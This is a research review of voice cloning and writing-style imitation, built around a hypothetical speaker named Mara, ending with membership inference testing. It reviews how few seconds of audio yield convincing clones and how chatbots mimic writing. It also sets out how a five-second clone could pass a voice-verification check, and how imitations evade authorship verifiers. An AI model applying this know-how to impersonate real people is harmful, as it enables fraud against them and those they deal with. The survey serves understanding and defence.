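A token-based system begins with a codec, a program that compresses sound into whole numbers. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec that cuts speech into 15 slices per second and represents each slice with ten codes, each with 4,096 possible values. Three seconds of Mara's speech become 450 codes. In the simplest method, continuation, the system puts these codes and their transcript before the new material and predicts new codes one at a time, much as a chatbot predicts words. The most likely continuation of a recording of Mara is more speech by Mara in the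 same room, so the new speech keeps her voice. The codec then turns the new codes back into sound.

Other systems summarise the reference recording first. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a compact token-based model. The system compresses the recording and its transcript into eight vectors and adds a speaker embedding of 192 numbers. The researchers trained the model to predict one utterance from a summary of a different utterance by the same person, so a useful summary had to keep what the two had in common, above all the voice.

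The summary also captures how the person was speaking. Given a fast reading by the same person, the model produced output 7.0% shorter than with a normal reading. Given a slow one, its output was 13.4% longer. If Mara was speaking quickly when someone recorded her, her cloned voice will probably speak quickly too.

Flow-matching systems such as VoiceBox treat cloning as filling a gap. During training, the developer hides part of a recording, mixes the hidden part with random noise, and trains the model to recover it from the text and the audio that remains. Leaving out a small correction, the mixture is

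mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × speech,

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for clean speech. The model learns to predict the direction from noise to speech, which is speech − noise. Suppose that one value in the sound should be 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. The direction is 1.2. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.2, and adding half of 1.2 gives the correct 0.8.

When someone uses the system, the reference takes the place of the remaining audio and the new sentence becomes the gap. The model fills the gap with noise and moves it towards speech in small steps. It needs to know how long the gap is, and *ZipVoice* (2025) gives a simple rule for this:

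new duration = reference duration × (length of new text / length of reference transcript).

A three-second reference with 45 units of text therefore gives a 90-unit sentence six seconds, and the clone speaks at about Mara's pace.

How closely a clone matches the speaker depends on the system's settings as well as the recording. Many systems use guidance, which means computing the direction with and without the text and reference and then exaggerating the difference. Kim and colleagues varied the strength of guidance in a version of VoiceBox that they had altered to forget ten speakers. Moving from no guidance to their usual setting raised the similarity of clones of people other than those ten from 0.552 to 0.631, with no change in the data.

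### What the standard measures capture

Most benchmarks report speaker similarity, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clone and a real recording. As with faces, comparing the clone with the reference clip it was made from inflates the score, so another recording of the same person makes a fairer test. Clark and colleagues scored an early version of ZONOS3-Mini both ways and got 0.580 against the reference and 0.522 against another recording.

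A clone can sound like the target speaker and still say the wrong words, so evaluators also report the word error rate. They transcribe the cloned speech with speech recognition software and count the words added, dropped or replaced, as a percentage of the words in the intended text. One dropped word and one wrong word in a ten-word sentence give 20%. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) shows why both measures are needed. Its Turkish cloning system skipped 21.9% of words when it continued the reference recording, but 1.7% when it used the reference only to set the voice. On clean references, speaker similarity was about 0.57 either way.

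A low error rate doesn't prove that a cloned voice is lifelike. In Clark and colleagues' tests across dozens of languages, the recognition software got 9.5% of words wrong in real recordings but only 4.7% in clones from the most accurate system, probably because cloned speech tends to be clearer than real speech.

The third common measure is the listener rating described earlier. Even real recordings of one person score below the maximum of 5, so a clone's rating of 3.8 would look mediocre if it were not compared with theirs. In *CtrlSpeech* (2026), real recordings from a set of audiobook recordings received 3.90, and clones received 3.81.

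Recognisers use different scales, so their similarity scores are not comparable even for the same audio. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Francis, Netzorg and colleagues, 2026) ran the output of six cloning systems through three recognisers. For one group of speakers, clones by one system, XTTS, averaged 0.536 on ECAPA-TDNN, 0.609 on ReDimNet and 0.636 on TitaNet. A new system that scored 0.60 would therefore seem better than XTTS if its developers had used ECAPA-TDNN and worse if they had used TitaNet.

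Recognisers can also fail to detect differences that people hear. Francis and colleagues had 16 listeners rate the similarity of clones from 0 to 100. For the same group, the listeners gave F5-TTS 75 and CosyVoice2 63, while ECAPA-TDNN gave the two systems nearly equal scores of 0.759 and 0.755. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that recognisers measure degrees of similarity poorly.

### How similarity grows with the amount of audio

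Longer references help, but each extra second adds less. Ma and colleagues cloned the voices of 30 people from the first 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds of a recording. The clones' similarity to a separate real recording averaged 0.378, 0.448, 0.518 and 0.569, respectively. Going from 3 to 6 seconds added 0.070 and going from 12 to 24 added 0.051, so the gain per second was about five times as large for the shorter clips. The experiment understates how much a short reference reduces similarity, because the researchers always took an additional speaker embedding from the full 24 seconds, which someone with only three seconds of Mara's speech could not do.

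Systems differ in how much audio they can use:

- In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity dropped sharply below two seconds and levelled off at four.
- In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' ratings rose only from 3.87 with two seconds to 4.03 with eight, a difference not much larger than the margins of error of about 0.1.
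- Saygili and colleagues' system improved from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. With references of a minute or more, its speech became largely unintelligible.

The number of seconds needed varies by system, but all these figures are under half a minute. Audio quality also matters. Saygili and colleagues got 0.637 from the first 20 seconds of each recording and 0.672 from the cleanest 20, a gain about as large as several extra seconds might bring. Loud background noise made their system skip between 29% and 49% of words.

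A five-second clone may already be good enough to pass a security check. PatientDesk AI, the company behind Alania-2, asks anyone who orders a higher-quality clone to read a random sentence aloud, and accepts the reading if its similarity score against the uploaded recordings is at least 0.45. In a test on 13 people, that threshold accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs and rejected an estimated 0.5% of genuine ones. The second rate is uncertain because there were only 84 genuine pairs, so a single rejection would have been 1.2%. If the check uses the same recogniser as the cloning tests, the average five-second clone would score well above the threshold. The service blocks generation of any sentence that a customer is currently supposed to read, evidently to prevent this, but another company's cloning tool would not have that restriction.

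Fine-tuning on the person's speech improves the likeness further. Saygili and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on one to five minutes of a person's speech, which took about two minutes on one high-end processor. Average similarity across four speakers rose from 0.651 with the best short reference to 0.770 with the adapter. One speaker's adapter scored lower after training on 580 seconds of audio (0.68) than after training on 78 seconds (0.72). The researchers suggest that matching the recording session matters more than length at this scale, though a single speaker is weak evidence.

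Older voice-cloning systems needed far more than a few seconds of speech. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) fine-tuned two of them on one to three hours of each famous person's speech, because they struggled to match a voice from a single reference. It found newer systems much better at doing this from one recording. Real speech is still valuable for fine-tuning when little of it is available. *ZeSTA* (2026) found that simply adding large amounts of cloned speech to a few genuine recordings makes the fine-tuned system's speech easier to understand but less like the speaker.

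Whether the person was in the pretraining data seems to matter least. Retraining VoiceBox without ten speakers barely reduced its ability to clone them, as described earlier. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) reports a similar pattern for F5-TTS, whose clones scored 0.657 for ten people from its training data and 0.668 for ten people from a different collection. The training clips came from a more varied collection than the other group's audiobook readings, so the comparison does not show that being in the training data is a disadvantage, but it does make a large advantage unlikely.

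### Clones beside real recordings

Current systems score close to real recordings, and sometimes above them. The table shows scores for the best clones in two recent comparisons and for pairs of real recordings of the same speakers. Scores can be compared within a row but not between the two sources.

| Test | Real recordings | Highest-scoring clones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech, 35 languages | 0.707 | 0.876 (OmniVoice) | Clark and colleagues |
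| Everyday online speech, 20 languages | 0.793 | 0.778 (VoxCPM2) | Clark and colleagues |
| English audiobooks | 0.69 | 0.65 (CtrlSpeech) | *CtrlSpeech* |
| Seed-TTS English test | 0.73 | 0.63 (CtrlSpeech) | *CtrlSpeech* |

A clone can copy the recording conditions of its reference, as noted earlier, so OmniVoice's higher score in the first row does not mean that it sounds more like people than they sound like themselves. The baseline in that row is also odd, because real recordings of clean read speech score lower than those of everyday speech, though they should be easier to match. The clean recordings come from a collection restored by software, which may have changed the voices slightly from clip to clip. The second row is more informative because its recordings are closer to what an impostor would find online. In that row, the best clones score only 0.015 below the real recordings.

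Developers can also train a system to score well on the test used to evaluate it. In the last stage of training, Clark and colleagues rewarded ZONOS3-Mini partly for its similarity score on ReDimNet, the recogniser they later used to evaluate it. Average similarity rose only from 0.798 to 0.812, so the reward explains little of the result. A score from a recogniser not used in training would still be better evidence.

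The lower rows show a wider gap, but listeners hardly noticed it. On the Seed-TTS test, they rated real recordings 3.85 for similarity and CtrlSpeech's clones 3.78.

Good voice cloning no longer requires a large company's service. ZONOS3-Mini is openly available and runs in real time on a phone. On clean speech in four languages, it scored 0.831, about the same as the commercial ElevenLabs v4 at 0.829. A company that refuses to clone Mara's voice on its own servers can't stop someone from cloning it with a model on their phone.

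### Whether people accept a clone as the speaker

The most direct evidence comes from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025). The researchers used recordings of 220 Americans answering 32 prompts, and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs from the first two answers. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The two clips in each pair contained different words, and the researchers never told the listeners that some voices might be artificial.

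| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same speaker | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding speakers | 11.1% |

The comparison with different people was hard because the researchers paired each speaker with the person whose voice a recogniser rated most similar. The low figure of 11.1% shows that listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything. For these medians, the earlier formula for relative resemblance gives (83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1) = 0.81, so the clones were about four-fifths of the way from a similar-sounding stranger to the real person. They were still less convincing than genuine recordings, since 27% of listeners accepted the clone every time, compared with 59% who accepted every genuine pair.

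Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. Unlike someone answering an unexpected phone call, the listeners knew that some clips were artificial and had heard examples of both kinds.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voice clones can seem more human than real people do, as some AI-generated faces can. The researchers used ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners rated how real the clones and the original speakers sounded, then classified each voice as human or AI-generated. The clones could sound as real as the humans but not more so. The researchers had cleaned all the recordings and removed breaths and hesitations,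 which made the human voices more like synthetic ones and the task harder. The experiment measured realism rather than identity, so a clone could be rated as fully human without sounding like the speaker it was made from.

Neither study used listeners who knew the speakers, and such listeners might be harder to fool. But ElevenLabs has released newer models since these experiments, so the results may underestimate current clones. Brief training is unlikely to help listeners much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed participants' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

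### What a count of training recordings can tell Mara

The number of recordings of a person in the training data is a poor measure of the risk that someone will clone their voice from a reference clip. The number of captioned photographs is more useful for faces generated from a name, because it is at least roughly related to the likeness. Even if a developer had used none of Mara's podcast, her voice could still be easy to clone, because an impostor can take 20 clean seconds directly from the podcast. Her exposure depends mainly on who can get a usable recording of her, and a voicemail greeting may be long enough.

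Alania-2 clones real people from short recordings, although 90% of the hours in its training audio are synthetic speech in voices that belong to no real person. This does not prove that a cloning system could do without real voices, because the other 1,772 hours are real speech from roughly 20,000 speakers, while the synthetic speech uses fewer than 3,000 voices.

Training data matters more for groups of speakers. Alania-2 learned from Turkish speech, and an early version reached a similarity of only 0.41 when it used an English recording to produce Turkish. A much larger model, also trained on many other languages, reached 0.64.

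Francis and colleagues also found differences by gender identity. For XTTS, listeners gave clones of speakers who are not cisgender an average of 43 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 55 for the other speakers. Two of the three recognisers showed no difference, and the third scored clones of the speakers who are not cisgender slightly higher. Three other systems did better on these speakers, so cloning does not always work worse for them. The listening test covered only four speakers from each group. Still, if Mara's voice is unusual for a system's training data, a published average may overstate or understate how well that system can imitate her.

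A count also matters more when someone has fine-tuned the model. Cai and colleagues show that outsiders can often detect whose recordings a developer used for fine-tuning, and the adapters described above are much better at imitating the person they were made for. However, this evidence is about a specific model and does not make Mara any safer from the many other systems that need only a reference.

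### A voice from a photograph

The argument so far assumes that someone supplies a recording. Press reports in February 2026 described an apparent exception, in which Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, produced a person's voice from a photograph. If no recording of the person reached the system by any route outside training, a close match would have to come from training or chance, and the number of training recordings could matter again.

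The model may have learned to connect the person's face with their voice. When a video generator trains on clips with sound, its training data pairs faces with voices. With enough clips of one person, it could associate that person's face with their voice, much as Stable Diffusion associates a celebrity's name with their face. This would be more likely for someone with hundreds of public videos than for someone with none.

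The model may also have built a plausible voice only from traits that a photograph suggests, such as age and sex. Systems can generate voices from such general traits. Alania-2, for example, creates new voices from written descriptions and got the requested gender right in 30 of 32 attempts. A generic voice of the right age, sex and accent can sound familiar, especially when it accompanies a moving image of the person. People are also more likely to report a striking match than the many failures, so a single example is weak evidence of how often such matches occur.

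Another possible explanation is that the service around the model identified the person and looked up a video, or used audio from another file the user had uploaded. The voice would then come from a reference that the user did not knowingly supply.

A resemblance alone cannot separate these explanations, but a controlled test could. The tester would take people with many public videos and others with none, upload a new photograph of each, and ask for the same neutral sentence several times with web access switched off. The tester would then compare each generated voice with real recordings of that person and of, say, 20 others of the same age, sex and accent. If the generated voices reflected only those traits, the photographed person would be the closest match about once in 21 attempts, and this would happen for three people in a row only about once in 9,261.

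If people with many public videos came first far more often than that, and people with none did not, the model had almost certainly trained on recordings of the first group. The test would not show which recordings were used, how many there were, or whether ByteDance had permission to use them. A negative result would not clear the company either, because a model can train on someone's speech without learning to produce their voice from a photograph.

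## Writing style: imitation, copying and what readers notice

A few seconds of speech are enough to clone Mara's voice, but a chatbot probably can't imitate her writing from a few samples. In most tests with ordinary people's writing, chatbots given such samples fail the checks that forensic linguists use, and the one that passed most often in a recent comparison copied a great deal. Fine-tuning a model on an author's books works so much better that readers prefer its imitations to those of trained writers.

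### How authorship verification works

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. A related task, authorship attribution, picks the most likely author from a list. Linguists sometimes give authorship evidence in court, and they have long had to deal with impostors. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but the linguists on the case could tell that his had a different grammatical function from hers.

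Software verifiers reduce such comparisons to a score. Some count shared sequences, as in n-gram tracing, which lists every run of, say, nine characters in each text and divides the number of shared runs by the number in the shorter list. Others, such as LUAR, compare style embeddings, which should be close together for texts by the same writer, whatever their subject.

Forensic scientists convert the score into a likelihood ratio:

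likelihood ratio = probability of the score if one person wrote both texts / probability of the score if two people did.

A ratio of 100 strongly supports a single author, a ratio of 1/100 supports two authors equally strongly, and a ratio of 1 supports neither. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the ratio, which is positive when the evidence favors one author and negative when it favors two.

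A verifier can mistake other similarities between two texts for a shared style, and a shared topic is the most misleading. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots a summary of a real text and asked them to write the text afresh, with either five samples of the author's work or none. For news articles written without samples, an attribution program still ranked the right journalist among its top five of 50 candidates 86% of the time, evidently because it had learned which subjects each journalist covers. To reduce this problem, Gupta and Ishihara asked for reviews of products in a different category from those in the samples. Zeng and Nini masked the content for their simpler verifiers by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels, leaving only punctuation and words such as "of" and "but" unchanged.

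Genre matters because people write differently to different readers. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a chatbot built to impersonate one private person. An early version that drew only on WhatsApp messages to family was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. Although both drew on the same person's real messages, a verifier might well attribute their output to two people.

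Length affects verifiers because a short text contains few examples of any habit. *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) used texts of about 250 tokens (words or parts of words), the minimum identified in earlier research. Gupta and Ishihara's reviews are about 700 words long. The length of the samples can also change the imitation. When Wang and colleagues gave the chatbots samples about as long as the text they wanted, the share of forum posts that an AI detector classified as human rose from 11% to 52%. But the share that came closest to the right author's stylistic profile fell from 72% to 57%, so whether the imitation improved depends on which measure is used.

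### Three reviews in a prompt

Gupta and Ishihara ran one of the most recent tests on ordinary writers. They took six reviews by each of 100 unusually consistent Amazon reviewers, split them into two groups of three, and gave each group to six chatbots with each of two prompts, producing 2,400 new reviews. In the simple prompt, they asked the chatbot only to learn the writing style and write a new review. In the detailed prompt, they also mentioned features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and told the chatbot not to copy sentences or phrases.

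An imitation counted as successful if its average distance from the samples, measured using LUAR embeddings, was below 0.2648. This threshold best separates pairs of human reviews by the same author, which are 0.1967 apart on average, from pairs by different authors, which are 0.3713 apart.

| Chatbot | Success, simple prompt | Success, detailed prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 32.5% |
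| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The real authors would have scored 100%, because Gupta and Ishihara chose only people whose reviews were all within the threshold of one another. Gemini's average distance of 0.3003 closes about 41% of the gap between a stranger and the author, but it is still above the threshold. Most of the other chatbots were further from the author than another human reviewer would be.

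That is possible because each chatbot has habits of its own. A classifier that sorted reviews into seven groups, one for humans and one for each chatbot, was right about 87% of the time. It identified more than 95% of the human reviews but fewer than 74% of Gemini's, which it most often mistook for human ones. Some of these habits may be trivial. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the classifier's most useful clues, and several appear twice in the published list, most likely because some of the texts have curly apostrophes and others straight ones. An impostor could change those in seconds.

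Consistent writers were easier to imitate. For Gemini, the variation among an author's reviews had a correlation of 0.66 with the imitation's distance from them. The correlation was weaker for the other chatbots and not statistically significant for DeepSeek. Part of this correlation is expected, because no single text can be close to three samples that are far apart. Authors with unusual styles were not reliably easier or harder to imitate.

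### Separating imitation from copying

Gupta and Ishihara then checked how much of each generated review was copied from the samples, and their findings change how Gemini's result should be interpreted. Gemini's 200 reviews from the simple prompt contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, and its 200 from the detailed prompt, which forbade copying, contained 690. That is an average of between three and four per review. The other chatbots' reviews contained between 1 and 47 such sentences per prompt. When the researchers compared each author's two groups of genuine reviews, they found only 58 identical sentences across all 100 authors.

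Gupta and Ishihara used a finer measure for near-copies, the Jaccard score. It is the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. One author had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini produced "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The sentences contain seven and eight sequences and share five, so the score is 5 / (7 + 8 − 5) = 0.5. The researchers averaged the highest score for each author. Gemini's average was above 0.90, compared with 0.33 between the authors' own reviews.

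LUAR cannot distinguish copied sentences from imitated ones, so the true rate at which Gemini imitates people might be much lower than 32.5%. The difference may not matter to an impostor, since text assembled from Mara's own phrases could fool a reader. But such text would not show that the model can write as she would on a subject she has never covered, and anyone with her published reviews could expose the copying with a text search.

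A good imitation should reuse some of the author's phrasing, because people repeat themselves. The chatbots other than Gemini mostly reused less of an author's phrasing than the author did. An instruction not to copy may make the imitation worse by discouraging the stock phrases that are part of a person's style.

A sound style test would measure how much the imitation overlaps with the writing samples and compare that with how much the person's own texts overlap with each other. It would then delete the copied sentences from the imitation and score the rest. Scoring a crude fake, made by pasting together sentences from the samples and changing the product names, would also help. If the fake scores as well as the chatbot, the chatbot's score is not evidence of imitation. For a fine-tuned model, the overlap check has to cover all the training text, because the model may have stored passages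 from any of it.

### Why the studies disagree

Zeng and Nini state in their title that prompted imitations do not evade verification, while Alperin and colleagues report success rates of up to 78%. The difference comes mostly from how they set up their tests.

Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one source text in each of three genres (emails, text messages and tweets) and asked it to rewrite them in the style of many different people. Their prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted three plans and five passages and voted on the best. Six verifiers rejected most of the results, and the elaborate prompts did no better than the single sentence. Some verifiers were better at rejecting the imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by the wrong person. For emails, the correct rejection rate of one verifier, LUAR, was 69% higher than usual.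 Zeng and Nini attribute this to GPT-4o's vocabulary being too varied. People reuse the same words and constructions, and the imitations lacked that repetition.

Alperin and colleagues used two smaller, openly available models, Mistral and Mixtral, to make other people's fan fiction look like the work of one of five prolific authors. Their system retrieved samples of the target author's stories, described their style, and rewrote the other person's text to match. The 78% is close to the best result for any author. The average was 50% for Mistral and 55% for Mixtral.

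| Study | Method | Texts | Success against verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Ishihara | Three samples in a prompt, six chatbots | Product reviews | 0% to 32.5% |
| Zeng and Nini | Rewriting with four kinds of prompt, GPT-4o | Emails, text messages, tweets | Most imitations rejected |
| Wang and colleagues | Five samples and a summary, six models | News, emails, forum posts, blogs | About 19% (blogs) to 96% (news and emails) |
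| Alperin and colleagues | Retrieval and rewriting, two open models | Fan fiction | 50% to 55% on average |

The verifier is a more convincing explanation for the higher figures than model capability or extra effort. Capability does not explain them, because Mistral, the weakest of the main models, did better than GPT 5.2. Extra effort is possible, but Zeng and Nini's elaborate prompts gained nothing. Alperin and colleagues tested a single verifier on short texts, and it made errors easily. Paraphrasing a story with no target author in mind was enough to hide who wrote it in up to 83% of cases. The impersonation test needs a similar control, in which the model paraphrases the story without samples of the target's work. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the successes came from imitating style and how many from verifier errors. Alperin and colleagues measured how well the rewriting kept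 the meaning of the original, but not how many phrases it took from the target's stories.

The most similar tests gave results that agree. LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations in Zeng and Nini's study and every review by GPT 5.2 in Gupta and Ishihara's. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, which copied text.

Wang and colleagues' results show the effect of genre. The table gives averages for the four models they tested, with and without samples. The last column shows how often the attribution program put the right author in its top five for genuine texts.

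| Kind of text | Passed verification: no samples → five samples | Right author in top five: no samples → five samples | Genuine texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94% → 96% | 86% → 90% | 95% |
| Emails | 85% → 96% | 28% → 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 53% → 61% | 19% → 30% | 90% |
| Blogs | 9% → 19% | 18% → 40% | 96% |

The chatbots scored highly on news, but they scored nearly as highly with no writing samples. The verifier compared each imitation with the article whose summary the chatbot had received, so the two shared a subject. A fairer measure is how far the samples moved the result from the no-sample level towards the level for genuine writing. For attribution, they closed about 61% of that gap for emails, 44% for news, 29% for blogs and 15% for forum posts. Zeng and Nini's verifiers were also least confident about emails and most confident about tweets. These two quite different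 studies suggest that an impostor would do better with Mara's work emails than with her casual posts.

### How much text a model needs

Adding samples to the prompt soon stops helping. Wang and colleagues tried two, four, six, eight and ten samples, and the scores hardly changed. In Alperin and colleagues' tests, the average success rate for the five authors was 46% with one story, 61% with three and 51% with all the available stories (four to eight). Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse. The share of emails with the right author in the top five fell from 69% to 36%, perhaps because samples on one topic show less of a writer's range.

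Fine-tuning makes better use of a larger collection of a person's writing than prompting does. *IMPersona* (2025) used private individuals' chat histories to build imitations of 12 people, which 114 participants judged. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the judges were acquaintances of the people imitated, and their set topics included whether a hot dog is a sandwich. The best fine-tuned model, which also had a memory of facts about the person, passed as that person in 44% of cases, compared with 25% for the best prompted model. *IMPersona* also reports that models fine-tuned on only 500 examples, a number of messages many people have sent to a single friend, could do better than the prompted ones, and that even family members were sometimes deceived.

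### What readers prefer

The largest test of fine-tuning on one author is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study of literary fiction and memoir. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of what the passage should contain. Three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same material. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passage to be imitated.

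The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original.

| Readers and question | AI passage chosen, prompted | AI passage chosen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer in style | 51% | 80% |
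| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, their odds ratio is

[p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))².

For p = 0.74 this is about 8.1, close to the reported 8.16. The percentages for prompted models in the table come from solving the same formula for p.

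The reversal among trained writers is large. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes the same pattern in an experiment with professionally trained writers. In later interviews, many of the writers who learned they had preferred the AI text began to value writing for its process and intention instead of its quality.

A win in this test means that the passage was closer to the author than a skilled human imitator's, not that readers would mistake it for the author's own. The contest was also uneven, because the model had trained on complete works and the writers had received 20 excerpts. The fine-tuned results rest on 30 passages, one per author. The researchers regenerated any passage that repeated the author's text or left out required content, and used GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward sentences. Removing repeated text makes copying an unlikely explanation for the result,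 but the raw output would contain more errors and possibly some copied text.

Readers may also have rewarded the model for sounding less like a chatbot, whether or not it sounded more like the author. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers marked down prompted passages that were easy to detect, partly because these were full of clichés. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask a model fine-tuned on Margaret Atwood's writing to imitate Salman Rushdie. If it did nearly as well as the model fine-tuned on Rushdie's, most of the gain would come from sounding less like a chatbot.

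General readers are unreliable judges of style. When they compared prompted passages with human ones, their agreement with one another on style was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 among the trained writers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found practically no correlation between how much of an author's work they had and readers' preferences, even though they had, for example, two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. But they trained the model once on the books of four authors with large collections, including Murakami, and three times on everyone else's, which would hide part of any benefit from having more text. The finding suggests that two books can be enough, but it doesn't show whether a dozen product reviews would be. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, so money is not much of an obstacle.

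### Prediction as a measure of style

A model's knowledge of a style can also be measured before it writes anything. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and its loss on a text is

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually comes next).

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model from scratch on each of eight classic authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. Every model had the same amount of training text, 643,041 tokens, and the researchers stopped training once the loss fell to 3.0. A lower loss means that the text was easier to predict, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of 3.0. The researchers then tested all the models on one held-back book by each author. In all ten repetitions, the model with the lowest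 loss on each book was the one trained on its author.

The losses also give a distance between two authors, A and B:

distance = ½ × (A's model on B's book + B's model on A's book − A's model on A's book − B's model on B's book).

If two models, each trained on one author's books, had losses of 4.1 and 4.0 on the other author's books and 3.4 and 3.5 on their own author's, the distance between the authors would be ½ × (8.1 − 6.9) = 0.6. The distance is small between authors with similar styles, such as L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote Oz books. The method attributed the disputed fifteenth book in that series to Thompson, as scholars now do.

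Subject matter explains some of these results, but not all of them. Models trained only on content words, such as nouns and verbs, could reliably tell six of the eight authors from the others. Models trained only on function words, such as "the" and "of", could do so for five, and models trained only on the grammatical category of each word could do so for three. Models trained on the full text also matched non-Oz books by Baum and Thompson to the right author.

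Copying cannot inflate this measure if the test book is new to the model. To apply it to Mara, a tester could compare a model's loss on her latest reviews before and after fine-tuning it on her older ones, and do the same for reviews by strangers. A larger drop for Mara would show that the model had learned something particular to her. The tester would need the model's probabilities, which a chatbot service may not provide. A model that predicts her sentences well may still write poor imitations, so a test of generated text is still needed.

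### Famous and ordinary authors

Some famous styles are easy even for people to imitate. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes an experiment in which online workers read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their own day in his manner. Two kinds of attribution software attributed these descriptions to McCarthy half the time. The workers used a lot of grim, descriptive language, so the programs may have responded to mood and vocabulary more than to deeper habits.

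A model has a further advantage with famous authors, because it has probably trained on their work and other people's discussion of it. For this reason, Alperin and colleagues left celebrities' tweets out of their impersonation test. Yet prompted chatbots failed to satisfy trained readers even when the target was a Nobel laureate and the prompt contained 20 excerpts. Fine-tuning improved the imitation of novelists, as it did for the private individuals in *IMPersona*. The method seems to matter more than fame, although none of these experiments compared famous and ordinary writers using the same amount of text and the same judges.

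Private people are harder to imitate partly because their writing is scattered. The person in *Who are you?* supplied ten years of messages from six platforms, and the chatbot retrieved relevant ones as it wrote. The chatbot still did not beat the real person when judges compared the two directly, and the politeness of its underlying model tended to override subtler traits. Its developers suggest fine-tuning as the next step.

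An impostor rarely faces such a demanding test. Gupta and Ishihara point out that an imitation that a verifier rejects can still deceive the person who receives it. Someone at Mara's office who gets a two-line email asking for a payment has no second email beside it to compare, and two lines are too little text for a verifier to help much.

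## Testing whether a person's data were used in training

A tester can use membership inference to investigate whether a developer trained a model on Mara's reviews or her podcast. This method relies on small differences between how a model behaves on its training data and on similar data from outside it. Imitation scores cannot answer this question. Membership inference works well on voice models fine-tuned on a few dozen people, but poorly on language models after ordinary pretraining. Several early results that seemed to show it working on those language models came from unfair comparisons.

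### Membership as a hypothesis test

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as a game. One player trains a model and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, this player picks an item from the training data. If it lands tails, they pick a new item from the same source. The other player receives the item, queries the model and guesses how the coin landed. The source must be the same in both cases, or the second player could guess from the item alone.

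The simplest test uses the model's loss, the measure of prediction error introduced in the last section. Training lowers the loss on training items, so a low loss suggests that an item was in the training data. But the loss also depends on how predictable the item is. A review that reads "Fast delivery, works well" will have a low loss whether or not the developer trained on it, and an eccentric review may have a high loss even after training.

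Carlini and colleagues correct for this with shadow models, also called reference models. These are imitations of the target model that the tester trains on random selections of similar data, half of which include the item. The tester records how each shadow model scores the item, then fits one bell curve to the scores of the models trained on it and another to the scores of the rest. The test result is a likelihood ratio, as in forensic authorship work:

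likelihood ratio = probability of the target's score if it trained on the item / probability of that score if it did not.

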